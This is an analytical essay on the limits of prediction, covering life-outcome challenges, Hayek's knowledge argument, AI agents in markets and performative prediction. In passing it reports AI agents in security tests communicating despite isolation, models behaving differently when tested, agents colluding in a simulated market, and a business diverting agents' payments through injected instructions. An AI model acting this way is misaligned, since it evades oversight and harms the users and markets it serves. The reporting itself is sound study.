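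*R*² = 1 − (sum of squared errors of the predictions) / (sum of squared errors from guessing the average).

Perfect predictions score 1, and guessing the average for everyone scores 0. That average comes from the families that the teams used to build their models. The best scores were about 0.2 for hardship and school grades and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A score of 0.2 means that the typical error, the square root of the average squared error, was only about 11% smaller than the error from guessing the average.

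The organisers also built a simple baseline from four variables. Three were the mother's race or ethnicity, education and marital status when the child was born. The fourth was the outcome itself, or something close to it, measured when the child was nine. The best models were only slightly better than this baseline, and many submitted models were worse. The teams used very different methods, yet their predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes. This suggests that the data limited the predictions more than the choice of method did.

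Sara McLanahan, one of the organisers, told Princeton's school of public affairs that either luck plays a major role in people's lives or social scientists' theories lack important variables (Princeton SPIA, 2020). Some researchers also suspected that a few thousand families were too few for machine learning (*Combining the Strengths of Dutch Survey and Register Data in a Data Challenge to Predict Fertility*, 2024).

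In *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024), Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues looked for missing variables by interviewing 40 of the families, including many whose children's grades had been much higher or lower than the best model predicted. A girl they call Bella had a happy early childhood, but after the survey at age nine her father died, her mother became depressed and her grades collapsed. A boy they call Charles did badly in the one term the survey measured, when he attended an online school from the basement and often played video games. No variable from the first nine years could have recorded these events.

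Other facts existed early enough to be used in the predictions, but the survey didn't record them. An elderly neighbour got a girl called Lola ready for school while her mother was involved in illegal activities, and Lola did better than predicted. Another girl, Hennessey, said in the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest answer available. In the interview she described physical fights and being thrown out of the house.

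Lundberg and colleagues divide the average squared error of a prediction into two parts. Irreducible error comes from differences in outcome among people whose recorded facts are identical. Learning error comes from wrongly estimating the average outcome for such people. Suppose two children answer every question the same way but have grades of 2 and 4. The best single prediction for both is 3, which has an average squared error of 1. If the model predicts 3.5 instead, the squared errors are 2.25 and 0.25, which average 1.25. Of that, 1 is irreducible error and 0.25 is learning error.

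More data can therefore help or hinder prediction. Adding families reduces the learning error but not the irreducible error. Adding questions may reduce the irreducible error, but it makes learning harder because fewer families share any given combination of answers. Even if all 12,942 variables were yes-or-no questions, there would be 2^12,942 possible combinations, far more than the number of people who have ever lived.

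A Dutch competition tested the effect of a much larger sample. Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026), in *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data*, asked 147 researchers to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child within three years. Some trained their models on official records of about four million people, while others used survey answers from fewer than a thousand people whose outcomes were known. The best model based on official records identified 64% of those who had a child, and 55% of its predicted births were correct. The best survey model identified 66%, and 91% of its predicted births were correct. Births were more common in the survey group, which made its task easier, but the larger sample gave no advantage even when Sivak and colleagues compared the two models on the same people. Unlike the official records, the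 survey included whether people intended to have children.

They also estimated how much luck limits such predictions. In a simulation, they assumed that the forecaster knew each person's age, partnership status and intentions, and that everyone acted on those intentions. Conception, miscarriage and contraceptive failure were still partly random. The best possible survey model scored between 0.86 and 0.94 on F1, a measure that combines the two percentages above and has a maximum of 1. The best real survey model scored 0.76. On these assumptions, luck in reproduction explains part of the shortfall, but much of it comes from other kinds of luck or from things that better data and methods might capture. *The AI Calculation Debate* (2024) reports that the legal scholar Cass Sunstein similarly attributes some failures of prediction to inadequate data rather than randomness.

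The organisers of the Fragile Families Challenge chose only six outcomes, which might have been unusually difficult to predict. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) used the same study to predict 484 outcomes at age 15, with up to 15,160 models for each. The median *R*² was 0.03, and for the median outcome the best procedure improved on a single-variable model by only 0.01. They have so far analysed half of the families and plan to repeat the work on the other half.

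Some outcomes were much more predictable, with scores of 0.62 for the child's height and 0.53 for household income. Even for height, a model that used only the child's sex and height at age nine did about as well as the elaborate procedure. Cantrell and colleagues also found that measures combining several survey answers had a median score of 0.06, compared with 0.02 for other outcomes. They had expected this because random variations in separate answers tend to cancel out.

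A prediction with a low *R*² can still be useful. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach for quantifying predictive accuracy with binary outcomes* points out that *R*² scores are hard to compare across yes-or-no outcomes, because some outcomes are much rarer than others. About 6% of the families in the Challenge's training data had been evicted. Suppose a model correctly identified a tenth of families as having a 20% risk of eviction and the rest as having a risk of about 4.4%. Its *R*² would be only about 0.04, but a charity with enough money to help one family in ten could use the prediction to choose which ones.

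### A model, its agents and a society

Most of these limits matter little for predicting a single reply from a trained model. Its developer has the weights and can copy the input exactly, so no information is missing and there is no measurement error to grow. The developer can find out the reply by running a copy of the model, provided the copy makes the same random choices and does the arithmetic in the same order. Predicting replies to inputs that nobody has tried is much harder. The developer may know roughly what customers will write but not the exact words, and a small change in wording can alter the answer. Studying the network's units one at a time may not help much either, because ordinary training does not require the weights to form separate modules.

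Small differences matter more in an agent, since each step affects the next. Suppose two runs of the routing agent have a 1% chance of diverging at each step. The chance that they still match after 500 steps is 0.99^500, or less than 1%. The two runs could use different drivers and still deliver every parcel on time, so the firm may not mind. It can test a copy of the software to measure how often diverging runs still deliver on time, as long as the simulated drivers behave like real ones.

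Perrow's concerns become more serious when several agents share a market. If three firms' agents each raise their prices within a second of losing a driver to another firm, prices could climb before anyone notices. The firm can loosen the coupling on its own side by letting its agent change a price only once every ten minutes, and the £80 filter limits what it will pay. Neither measure requires the firm to predict its rivals, but it can't impose the same rules on them, and in practice it won't have copies of their agents.

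A society faces all of these difficulties at once, and its members may also change their behaviour when they hear a forecast. The Fragile Families results are direct evidence about people, not AI systems. They bear on AI where a system tries to predict people's lives, or where its results depend on what people do. But in those cases, as Lundberg and colleagues point out, researchers can still estimate a group's average well even when its members vary a great deal.

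The delivery firm, for instance, may not know which of its 200 drivers will cancel next Friday. If each has a 4% chance of cancelling, it should expect about eight cancellations, and 14 spare drivers would be enough on roughly 98 Fridays in 100. That calculation assumes the drivers cancel independently, so it would fail on the night of a cup final, when many might cancel to watch the match.

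## Spontaneous order and whether the argument applies to AI

On the night of a cup final, a delivery firm's agent finds that a route which cost £60 last week now costs £75, and it postpones the parcels that aren't worth the extra £15. The firm doesn't need to know why drivers are scarce. The economist Friedrich Hayek based his case against central planning on reactions like this, and over the next thirty years developed it into a general account of what anyone can know about a complex order. Some writers now use that account to argue that AI can't replace markets. Others apply it to the inside of a neural network, or to groups of AI agents that deal with one another. It fits some of these subjects much better than others, because it depends on who holds the relevant knowledge and whether they can pass it on.

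### Hayek's argument

*The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) focuses mainly on what people know about their own circumstances at a particular moment, such as that a machine is idle or a ship is about to sail half empty. A committee of experts might manage to collect most of the scientific knowledge that an economy uses, but this local knowledge soon goes out of date. Some of it is also tacit, meaning people can use it but can't easily put it into words. Statistics leave much of it out because they lump together things that differ in location or quality. A figure of 40 available vans, for example, doesn't show that one has a faulty refrigerator, or that its driver knows which hospital door is open at night.

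Hayek's best-known example is tin. If a mine closes, or someone finds a new use for tin, the price rises. Users then economise on tin and switch to substitutes, though most of them never learn why the price rose. Hayek thought it remarkable that thousands of people move in the right direction without anyone giving an order, though he did not claim that their adjustments are perfect.

In "The Theory of Complex Phenomena" (1964), Hayek asked what a scientist can predict about such an order. His model was Darwin's theory of evolution, which can't predict what species will appear next but does rule out horses suddenly giving birth to winged foals. Such a "pattern prediction" can therefore turn out to be false, even though it specifies no particular event. The business scholar Mihnea Moldoveanu, who introduces a reprint of the paper, compares pattern predictions with those of chaos theory, which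 Lorenz was founding at about the same time.

The first volume of *Law, Legislation and Liberty* (1973) contrasts a *taxis*, a made order such as a business firm, with a *cosmos*, a grown or spontaneous order such as a language. Hayek held that a made order can be only as complex as its maker can grasp, whereas a grown order has no such limit. He thought people could still influence a grown order by creating the conditions in which it forms, much as a chemist can produce a crystal without being able to put each atom in place. He also allowed that people might deliberately write all the rules from which a spontaneous order arises.

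In his Nobel lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge* (1974), Hayek explained why averages don't solve the problem. Markets have what the mathematician Warren Weaver called organised complexity, in which the result depends on how the parts are connected as well as on how common each type is. Hayek compared a market to a ball game between well-matched players. Someone who knew the state of each player's attention, heart and muscles at every moment could probably predict the score, but nobody can find out those facts. A spectator who knows the rules can still say what kinds of moves to expect.

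The argument as a whole has six steps:

1. People hold the knowledge that an economy needs in scattered pieces, and much of it concerns passing local circumstances.
2. They can't convey all of it to one place in time for anyone there to use it.
3. Prices let people respond to one another's knowledge without sharing it.
4. In a complex order, particular outcomes depend on particular facts about the members and their connections, and averages can't replace those facts.
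5. Anyone who lacks the facts can therefore predict patterns but not particular outcomes.
6. A government should maintain general rules and leave the outcomes to the people who have the facts.

The claims about where knowledge lies, whether it can be passed on and what prices do are empirical, and new technology could change whether they are true. The claim about averages is partly a definition of organised complexity, though only evidence can show whether a given market fits that definition. The limit on prediction follows from the earlier steps. The advice to governments needs more support because it also assumes that markets use people's knowledge well enough and that the results are fair enough to accept.

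### The calculation debate

Hayek joined an argument that had begun in Vienna after the First World War. As Knowledge Problem's *AI and Economic Calculation* recounts, the economist Otto Neurath believed the war had shown that governments could plan a complex economy, perhaps even without money. Ludwig von Mises replied in 1920 that a planner without market prices for machines and materials couldn't tell whether a project was worth its cost.

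In 1936 the Polish socialist Oskar Lange answered that a planning board could post a price for every good and tell factory managers to treat the prices as fixed. The board would raise a price when it saw a shortage and lower it when it saw a surplus. It would not need to know any factory's circumstances, because it would be copying the market's trial and error. By the 1960s Lange thought that computers could do the job faster, and he described the market as a "computing device of the pre-electronic age". The Daily Economy's *The Knowledge Socialists (Still) Can’t Calculate* quotes this description and rejects it.

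Lange was largely right about the computing. Suppose an economy makes a million products, each from 100 others. Solving the equations for how much of each to produce would take about 3 × 10^17 multiplications by the usual schoolbook method. But because each product uses so few of the others, a program can start with a guess and improve it in rounds of 100 million multiplications. Each round takes a laptop about a second. Paul Cockshott and Allin Cottrell made a similar case for computerised planning in the 1990s. Hayek conceded the point in his Nobel lecture, where he said that once someone had the facts, modern computers could easily derive the predictions. The planner's harder task is to keep 100 million figures accurate while factories break down and customers change their minds.

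The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Friedrich Hayek* attributes to him the stronger claim that some of the information doesn't exist until people trade. A driver may not know the least she would accept for a night shift until someone makes her an offer. If so, no survey could collect the figure beforehand, however good the computer. This is a serious objection to calculating prices without any buying and selling. It is a weaker objection to Lange's board, which would make offers and observe how people responded. Lange's critics then have to argue that the board would react too slowly, or that managers who don't bear their own losses would respond carelessly.

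In *Friedrich Hayek and the Market Algorithm* (2017), Samuel Bowles, Alan Kirman and Rajiv Sethi accept that a market processes scattered information, but deny that Hayek's free-market policies follow from this. People who respond sensibly to prices may still fail to coordinate. Suppose drivers decide whether to work by looking at yesterday's price. At a price of *p* pounds, 3*p* − 50 drivers turn up the next day, and firms want to fill 200 − 2*p* routes. The two numbers match at £50, with 100 drivers for 100 routes. But if the price is £54 one day, 112 drivers come the next, and the firms will hire them all only at £44. That price attracts 82 drivers the following day, so the price rises to £59, then falls to £36.50 the day after. The swings grow even though each driver is following the price. Drivers who noticed the pattern might calm the market by betting against it, so the example shows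 only that prices can't guarantee coordination, not that markets usually behave like this.

Acemoglu (2023) reads Hayek as an advocate of decentralisation in general, and notes that people have used Hayek's arguments for decades to oppose all kinds of regulation. Hayek's 1945 essay gives this broader reading some support, because it places monopoly halfway between central planning and competition. His objection to central planning would then apply to a company that ran most of an industry with one AI system, as it does to a government ministry.

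### Whether AI could replace markets

In a 2025 *Wall Street Journal* article, reprinted by Human Progress, Marian Tupy and Peter Boettke criticise three recent proposals for an economy guided by AI. The law professor Ted Parson imagines a system called Max, which would add taxes and subsidies to market prices until they reflected harms such as pollution. The computer scientist Spyridon Samothrakis proposes a network of data centres that would schedule production by reinforcement learning. The economist Leo Schlichter wants AI to reduce output and keep the economy within ecological limits.

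Tupy and Boettke reply that prices come from people bidding with their own money for scarce things. A simulated market can't reproduce this, they argue, because nobody in it gains or loses anything. This argument is strong against a system that would abolish trade, but weaker against Max, which would adjust the prices people pay but let them keep trading. They also object that AI learns only from the past and so can't discover what nobody has imagined. But human entrepreneurs have no data from the future either. They risk money on a guess, and a firm could do the same with an AI's guess.

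At least one AI company has adopted Hayek's argument. Thinking Machines says that central planning failed because productive knowledge is tacit, local and private, and predicts that any centralised intelligence will have the same trouble, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted by DBx (2026) on the blog Café Hayek.

According to The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously*, Sunstein regards the old dispute over planning and the new one over AI as the same dispute. He argues that AI can't predict whether two people will fall in love, for example, because the answer may depend on anything from childhood experiences to that morning's weather. He also cites the Fragile Families Challenge, though his description of its models as only slightly better than chance understates how well they predicted some of the outcomes. He concedes that AI may be able to give an accurate range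 of probabilities even for a complex system, though for some questions the range will never become narrow enough to be useful. His examples count more against complete prediction than against planning, because planners can often work with such ranges. A health service needs to know roughly how many babies to expect, but not which couples will have them.

The most direct challenge to Hayek comes from economists who think AI will make local knowledge transferable. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) model a headquarters and two local managers. Each can invest effort in ways that no contract could specify, such as learning what people in a neighbourhood like to eat. They then divide the proceeds by the Shapley value, which pays each party the average of what it would add across every order in which the three could join the business one at a time. The two managers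 can't do business together without the headquarters.

In half of these orders, a manager joins before the headquarters and adds only what the manager could earn alone. In a sixth, the manager joins after the headquarters but before the other manager. In the remaining third, the manager joins last and adds the same amount whoever owns the equipment.

Let *v* be the value of a little more effort when a manager works with the headquarters, using only the manager's own site. Managers who own their equipment can obtain a fraction *α* of this value alone. If the headquarters owns the equipment at both sites, it can coordinate them, which multiplies *v* by *λ*. A manager then has more reason to make an effort under central ownership if

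*λv*/6 > *v*/6 + *αv*/2, or *λ* > 1 + 3*α*.

The headquarters always has at least as much reason to make an effort when it owns the equipment, so central ownership is better whenever this condition holds. For example, if a manager could obtain a fifth of the value on their own, coordination would have to raise the value by more than 60%.

The model reflects Hayek's point when only the managers can hold the local knowledge. Equipment at the second site is then useless to headquarters unless the second manager takes part, so the gain from *λ* disappears when only one manager has joined, and local ownership becomes the better arrangement. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI can reverse this by recording what the managers know, so that headquarters can own the knowledge along with the equipment.

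It would also need to process everything it received. With 50 sites and the same *α* of a fifth, a headquarters that can coordinate only ten of them is sure to do better than local owners if *λ* exceeds about 6. If AI lets it coordinate all 50, a *λ* of about 1.2 is enough.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find early signs of such a change in American shops. In the 1980s, software at the head office of Mrs. Fields Cookies told each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. Between 1977 and 2007, the share of retail sales and jobs in single-shop businesses fell from about half to a third. Most of this happened long before current AI, and the companies involved still bought supplies and competed for customers in markets. The evidence bears on how large a planned firm can become, but doesn't show that an economy could work without prices. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also accept that people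 may keep an advantage in rare situations that leave little data, that some decisions can't wait for a message to reach the centre, and that laws may require a human to decide. They expect these exceptions to cover a shrinking share of the economy.

In Marginal Revolution's *AIs and Spontaneous Order* (2025), the economist Alex Tabarrok adds that AI systems will themselves buy and sell, so each will have to allow for what the others do. Greater computing power will therefore make the economy more complex as well as planners more capable. Suppose ten rival agents each choose among ten pricing strategies, which gives 10^10 possible combinations. If better software doubles each agent's choices to 20, the number of combinations rises about a thousandfold, so a planner whose computer was only twice as fast would fall behind.

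Tabarrok assumes that no AI will be far ahead of the rest and that there will be millions of separate participants. The concentration that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict would undermine both assumptions. A market in which most firms rented the same model would also undermine them, since copies may react to the same news in much the same way.

Complicated participants don't always produce a complicated result, either. Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder showed in 1993 that computer programs bidding at random, restricted only by a rule against trading at a loss, could capture nearly all the possible gains from trade in a double auction, where buyers and sellers both call out prices. The rules of the auction made the total gains predictable, even though nobody could have predicted a particular trade. Tabarrok's argument is therefore more convincing about predicting next week's prices than about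 predicting how well a market will perform overall.

### A trained network as a grown order

Dean Ball, in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, calls neural networks "prototypical examples of emergent orders" because developers grow them more than design them. Ball believes that such orders nearly always resist rational explanation, so he advises lawmakers not to demand perfect explanations of AI systems. Following Stephen Wolfram, he suspects that networks forced to be understandable would be less powerful.

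Ball is right that nobody designs the details. Emergent misalignment, for example, surprised the researchers who had chosen every training example. But Hayek's main reason for thinking such details can't be predicted doesn't apply. No single mind can gather the facts that determine a market's prices, but one computer holds all the facts that determine a network's output for a given input. Ball notes that researchers can measure everything inside a network exactly. By the reasoning of Hayek's Nobel lecture, prediction should be straightforward.

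Developers can't fully predict what a trained network will do, at least for inputs that nobody has yet tried. *Lesser Degrees of Explanation*, by the philosopher Scott Scheall, separates two problems in Hayek's work. A forecaster may lack data, or may have all the data but lack a theory good enough to use them. People forecasting markets face both problems, while people forecasting a trained network's behavior mainly lack theory. In a similar example, Hayek thought that someone who collected statistics on what a group of computers did would learn little without the programs they were running. The developers of a language model have the program but can't read it as they would read ordinary code. Better theory could reduce this difficulty, and Hayek's argument about scattered knowledge doesn't imply that researchers will fail to find it.

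Developers can also intervene in a network in ways that nobody can intervene in an economy. Betley and colleagues, for example, trained copies of one model on different data and compared the results, and OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o and went back to an earlier one. An economist can't rerun a year with one law changed, and a government can't return an economy to an earlier state. Developers also choose a network's training objective, whereas nobody chose one for the market as a whole, though each participant has aims.

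Ball also argues that intelligent things are inherently unpredictable. A chess program is a counterexample. An amateur can't predict its next move but can be almost certain that it will win, because the program's skill makes its moves harder to predict and the result easier. Whether predicting the result is enough depends on whether the people affected also care how the program reaches it.

Hayek's argument applies again once a network begins to act among people. A firm that can copy its routing agent still can't copy the drivers. The agent's weights contain no record that one driver's child fell ill this morning, though that may determine which routes he accepts.

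### Orders among AI agents

Groups of agents can develop their own conventions. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli (2025) had groups of 24 to 200 language-model agents play a naming game. In each round, the software paired agents at random, and each agent picked a name from a list, such as a letter of the alphabet. Both agents in a pair earned points if their names matched and lost points if they didn't. An agent could remember only its last few rounds, and nobody told it that it belonged to a larger group. Even so, the groups settled on a single name that nearly all the agents used.

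The groups also favoured some names over others, even where agents had shown no preference when tested alone. A small difference in how agents respond to failure could cause this. Suppose agents start by choosing A or B equally often. After a mismatch, those that chose B switch half the time, and those that chose A switch 30% of the time. For every 100 mismatched pairs, 50 agents move to A and 30 move to B, so the group drifts towards A. Someone who tested only the agents' first choices would see no preference. A small committed minority could sometimes make a whole group change its convention, though the size it needed varied widely between models.

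These experiments show that a group can have a bias that tests of its members would miss. They are less informative about agents in ordinary use, because the researchers rewarded agreement directly and the choice of a letter had no other consequences. But coordination can also arise where the designers don't want it. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) recounts that in OpenAI's security tests of July 2026, agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to communicate and divided tasks among themselves.

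A market requires more of its members than a shared convention does, because buyers have to compare offers. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), from Microsoft, describes a simulated market in which 100 agents acted for customers and 300 for businesses such as restaurants. The customers' agents searched for suitable businesses, messaged them and paid for what they chose. The researchers had invented the customers' needs, so they could calculate how much each customer would gain from the best possible choices and compare this with what the agents achieved.

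The best models came close to that ideal only when the search tool had already found them suitable businesses, and their results became much worse as the market grew. All the models strongly favoured the first offer they received, so replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times as much advantage as offering better quality. With some models, including GPT-4o, a dishonest business could divert all of their payments to itself by inserting instructions into its messages.

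Hayek's case for markets assumes that buyers respond to prices and quality. If they mostly respond to speed, businesses will invest in faster replies, and a good cook's knowledge of food will have little effect on who gets the orders. Newer models have replaced the ones in the study and may compare offers more carefully. But the lack of central control isn't enough to give a market of AI agents the merits of a human market.

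### Setting rules without setting outcomes

At the end of his Nobel lecture, Hayek advised people to treat society as a gardener treats plants, by providing good conditions for growth, and not as a craftsman shapes an object. The operator of the delivery market could apply this advice to the nine-hour limit, which fails when a driver works for three firms. It could require every firm to record driving time in a shared register, and refuse any booking that would take a driver over the limit. The limit would then hold across the market as long as all driving was recorded, and the operator would not have to decide who drives where or at what price.

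One experiment offers direct evidence that such rules can change how AI agents behave as a group. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, placed language-model agents in a Cournot market, where sellers decide how much to produce and the total determines the price. Suppose there are two sellers with no costs, and the price is 100 minus their combined output. If each maximizes its own profit given the other's output, each produces about 33 units and earns about 1,111. If they agree to produce only 25 each, the price rises to 50 and each earns 1,250, at their customers' expense.

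The researchers compared three versions of their market, with 90 runs of each. In the first, the agents had no rule against collusion. In the second, their instructions banned it. In the third, a public document set out which conduct was allowed, what penalties would follow evidence of collusion and how an offender could return to good standing, and separate software enforced these rules. Severe collusion occurred in half of the runs without a rule and in 5.6% of those with enforcement. The written ban alone brought no reliable improvement.

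This is good evidence that enforcement mattered in that market. But the designers knew in advance what harm to look for, and their software could observe every seller's decisions. A real market operator may not see private messages between sellers, and may face misconduct that its rules don't cover. Designers who set rules still have to write a specification, though it can be shorter than a specification of every transaction.

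Other work on institutions for AI consists mainly of proposals. Törnberg derives seven principles from research on human institutions and applies them to science done by AI. They include making authority open to challenge and keeping agents' judgements independent of one another. In one scheme, an agent's operator would earn credits when the agent reviewed other agents' papers, and spend them to submit the agent's own. Törnberg acknowledges that this might encourage superficial reviews or collusion between reviewers. He runs MoltJournal, a journal for AI agents that puts several of the principles into practice, but he reports no results from it and presents the principles as ideas to test.

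Chai (2026), in *Alignment as Institutional Design*, proposes using similar rules inside a single AI system. Its designers would divide it into modules for functions such as exploration, reasoning and rule-keeping, which would compete for computing resources. A module that behaved badly would lose resources, so good behaviour would be its best option. Chai compares this to property rights, which make trade a better option than theft. The argument is conceptual, and designers would still have to decide how the system measures a module's contribution. That measure would be a proxy, and like any other objective, it could leave something out. Chai aims to make bad behaviour disadvantageous, detectable and correctable, but does not promise perfect behaviour.

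Researchers can test such proposals on AI agents more rigorously than on people. Törnberg suggests giving populations of agents the same models, tasks and resources but different rules, then measuring what they achieve and whether they stay within the limits people have set. Repeated runs would show how much of the difference in results was due to chance. The delivery market's operator could test its register this way before imposing it on real firms, but it would have to repeat the test whenever those firms replaced their agents.

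## Systems that react to being predicted or tested

Even if no firm replaces its agent, a forecast about the delivery market may fail because people react to it. If the market's operator announces that traffic will jam the river road on Friday morning, some drivers will choose another route and the jam may never form. Similarly, some AI models behave differently when they detect a test.

### Forecasts that change their own outcome

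The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate public forecasts of the economy are generally impossible because people react to them, as Perdomo (2025) recounts in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*. If a forecaster changes the forecast to allow for that reaction, people react to the new forecast in turn, and so on without end.

Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) showed in *The Predictability of Social Events* that this conclusion doesn't follow. Let *R*(*p*) be the outcome after people hear a forecast *p*. The forecast is correct if *R*(*p*) = *p*. A correct forecast exists whenever the outcome stays within fixed limits and the reaction is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

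The reason is easy to see for a share between 0 and 1. A forecast of 0 can't be too high, and a forecast of 1 can't be too low. If the outcome changes smoothly as the forecast rises from 0 to 1, the two must be equal at some point. Grunberg and Modigliani used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which extends this reasoning to many quantities at once.

For example, suppose the share of drivers who take the river road after a forecast *p* is 0.8 − 0.5*p*. The forecast is correct when *p* = 0.8 − 0.5*p*, which gives about 0.53. Drivers react more strongly to forecasts for the ring road, where the share is 1.4 − 1.5*p*, limited to the range 0 to 1, and the correct forecast is 0.56. A traffic service that doesn't know these formulas might start by forecasting 0.6 for both roads and then, each day, forecast the share it saw the day before.

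| Day | River road forecast | Ring road forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.550 | 0.650 |
| 4 | 0.525 | 0.425 |
| 5 | 0.538 | 0.763 |
| 6 | 0.531 | 0.256 |
| 7 | 0.534 | 1.000 |
| 8 | 0.533 | 0.000 |

The error halves each day on the river road but grows by half each day on the ring road, until the service alternates between forecasting everybody and forecasting nobody. A published forecast of 0.56 for the ring road would still have been right. In *Reflexive Prediction* (1965), Grunberg and Modigliani corrected a philosopher who thought their theorem depended on successive revisions converging.

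The service could find the ring road's correct forecast in other ways. If the reaction is known to follow a straight line, the service can work out that line from the first two days. It could also move its forecast only halfway towards the latest share each day, which would give 0.6, 0.55, 0.563 and 0.559.

These methods assume that the reaction stays the same from day to day. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, objects that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster must know the whole reaction, including how much people believe the forecast, and so may never find a correct forecast. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that under uncertainty a statistically correct public forecast may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecast uses only a very narrow class of data.

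A small change in a forecast can also change people's behavior abruptly. Suppose a navigation app sends every driver to the river road if the road is forecast to be less than half full, and otherwise sends nobody. No single forecast can then be right. But if the forecaster tosses a coin each day to choose between a forecast of one half and one just below it, the forecasts will match the average outcome. Perdomo proves that forecasters can efficiently find forecasts that are right on average in this way, however abruptly people react. His proof assumes that outcomes stay within fixed limits and that the forecast doesn't change the facts the forecaster started from. He also shows that such forecasts may explain none of the variation in outcomes. In the river road example, the forecast is always about one half, although the road is either full or empty each day.

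Some forecasts come true because people believe them. Palacio-Vera calls people who avoid what they expect others to do "hermits" (drivers avoiding jams, for example) and people who copy it "trackers" (depositors in a bank run). If depositors believe a forecast that everyone will withdraw their money, they have a good reason to withdraw theirs, which makes the forecast correct. A forecast of calm might have proved correct too.

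### Retraining on data that a model has influenced

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies the same feedback in machine learning. The paper calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge the borrower more interest, which makes default more likely. When data change, companies often retrain their models on the latest data, much as the traffic service revised its forecast each morning.

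A model is performatively stable if retraining it on data produced by its own use would give the same model. Let *D*(*θ*) be the distribution of cases that results from using a model with parameters *θ*. The parameters *θ*\* are stable if no other parameters give a lower average loss on cases from *D*(*θ*\*).

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

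*ε* < *γ*/*β*.

- *ε* measures how strongly the data respond to the model. If two sets of parameters are a distance *d* apart, the resulting distributions are at most *εd* apart.
- *γ* measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point. It must be greater than zero.
- *β* limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes when the parameters or the data change.

If the traffic service uses squared error as its loss, *γ* and *β* both equal 2, so the condition is *ε* < 1. The river road, with an *ε* of 0.5, meets this condition, but the ring road, with an *ε* of 1.5, does not.

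The condition is sufficient, but retraining can sometimes succeed without it. Perdomo and colleagues also constructed examples in which dropping any one of their assumptions prevents convergence. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) therefore warns that convergence isn't guaranteed when an assumption fails. Large neural networks generally don't have losses with the required shape, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that retraining them will converge. Language models can also influence their own later training data when text they generate is posted on the internet. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) cites several studies in which repeated training on generated text made models degenerate, for example by losing part of the range of the original data.

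A stable model can still be harmful. Suppose a bank's default rate is 5% plus half the rate it predicts, because it charges higher interest when it predicts more defaults. A prediction of 10% is stable because 10% of borrowers then default. If the bank had charged everyone the interest rate it sets when it predicts no defaults, only 5% would have defaulted.

### The Lucas critique

Policies can change behaviour even when nobody publishes a forecast. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that a pattern in past data may disappear once a government bases a policy on it, because people had chosen their behaviour with the old policy in mind.

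His best-known example concerns inflation and unemployment. Suppose unemployment is 5% minus half the amount by which inflation exceeds what people expect. Inflation has varied around 2% for many years, and people expect 2%. An economist sees that unemployment was 5% in years with 2% inflation and 4% in years with 4% inflation. The government therefore aims for 6% inflation and expects unemployment of 3%. This may work for a year. But once workers and firms expect 6%, they allow for it in their wages and prices, and unemployment returns to 5% while inflation stays at 6%.

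Lucas wanted economists to model people's aims and how they form expectations, since these should change less when policy changes. But economists may get the model of expectations wrong. The delivery firm would face this problem if it used last year's refusals to predict how drivers will respond to a new agent that never raises its first offer. Drivers may have refused those offers only because the old agent tended to follow a refusal with a better one.

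### Rational players who cannot learn to predict each other

In these examples, one forecaster faces a public. When two rational players try to predict each other, at least one may fail however long they play. Dean Foster and Peyton Young (2001) proved this for a class of games in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*. Their theorem makes these assumptions:

- Two players repeat the same game forever. Each has a finite number of actions and sees everything the other does.
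- The game is almost zero-sum, so one player's gain is roughly the other's loss. In every equilibrium of the exactly zero-sum version, both players choose at random among all their actions.
- Before play begins, chance adds a small amount to each payoff, drawn from a continuous range. The players know how chance draws these amounts, but each learns only their own payoffs.
- Each player is perfectly rational, and so always maximises their expected payoff given their forecasts. Later payoffs count for less than earlier ones.
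- The players learn about each other only from the actions they observe.

If the added amounts are small enough, it is certain for almost all payoffs that at least one player never learns to predict the other, whatever learning rules the players use. Learning to predict means that the average squared error in the forecast probabilities falls to zero over time. A player can meet this standard despite occasional mistakes, and without guessing the result of the opponent's coin toss.

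For example, a parking inspector and a driver who never pays might each choose between Mill Street and Church Street every day. The inspector wants to pick the driver's street, and the driver wants to avoid her. If the driver confidently expects her in Mill Street, he will park in Church Street. An inspector who predicts well will foresee this and go to Church Street, which makes the driver's forecast wrong. They can therefore both predict well only if at least one of them chooses at random.

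A perfectly rational player will do that only if both streets have exactly the same expected payoff. Suppose the driver loses *a* if she finds him in Mill Street and *b* if she finds him in Church Street, and he thinks she will go to Mill Street with probability *q*. He is indifferent only if *qa* = (1 − *q*)*b*. His past observations determine *q*, while *a* and *b* could have been any numbers in a continuous range, so the chance that the two sides are exactly equal is zero. This version covers players who think only about today, and the full proof extends it to players who plan ahead.

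Foster and Young point out that an outside observer may still see regular averages, such as the inspector spending 60% of her days in Mill Street. They also discuss Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer, who had proved that players do learn to predict their opponents if they initially give some probability, however small, to the strategies those opponents actually use. That condition is hard to meet in games like this one.

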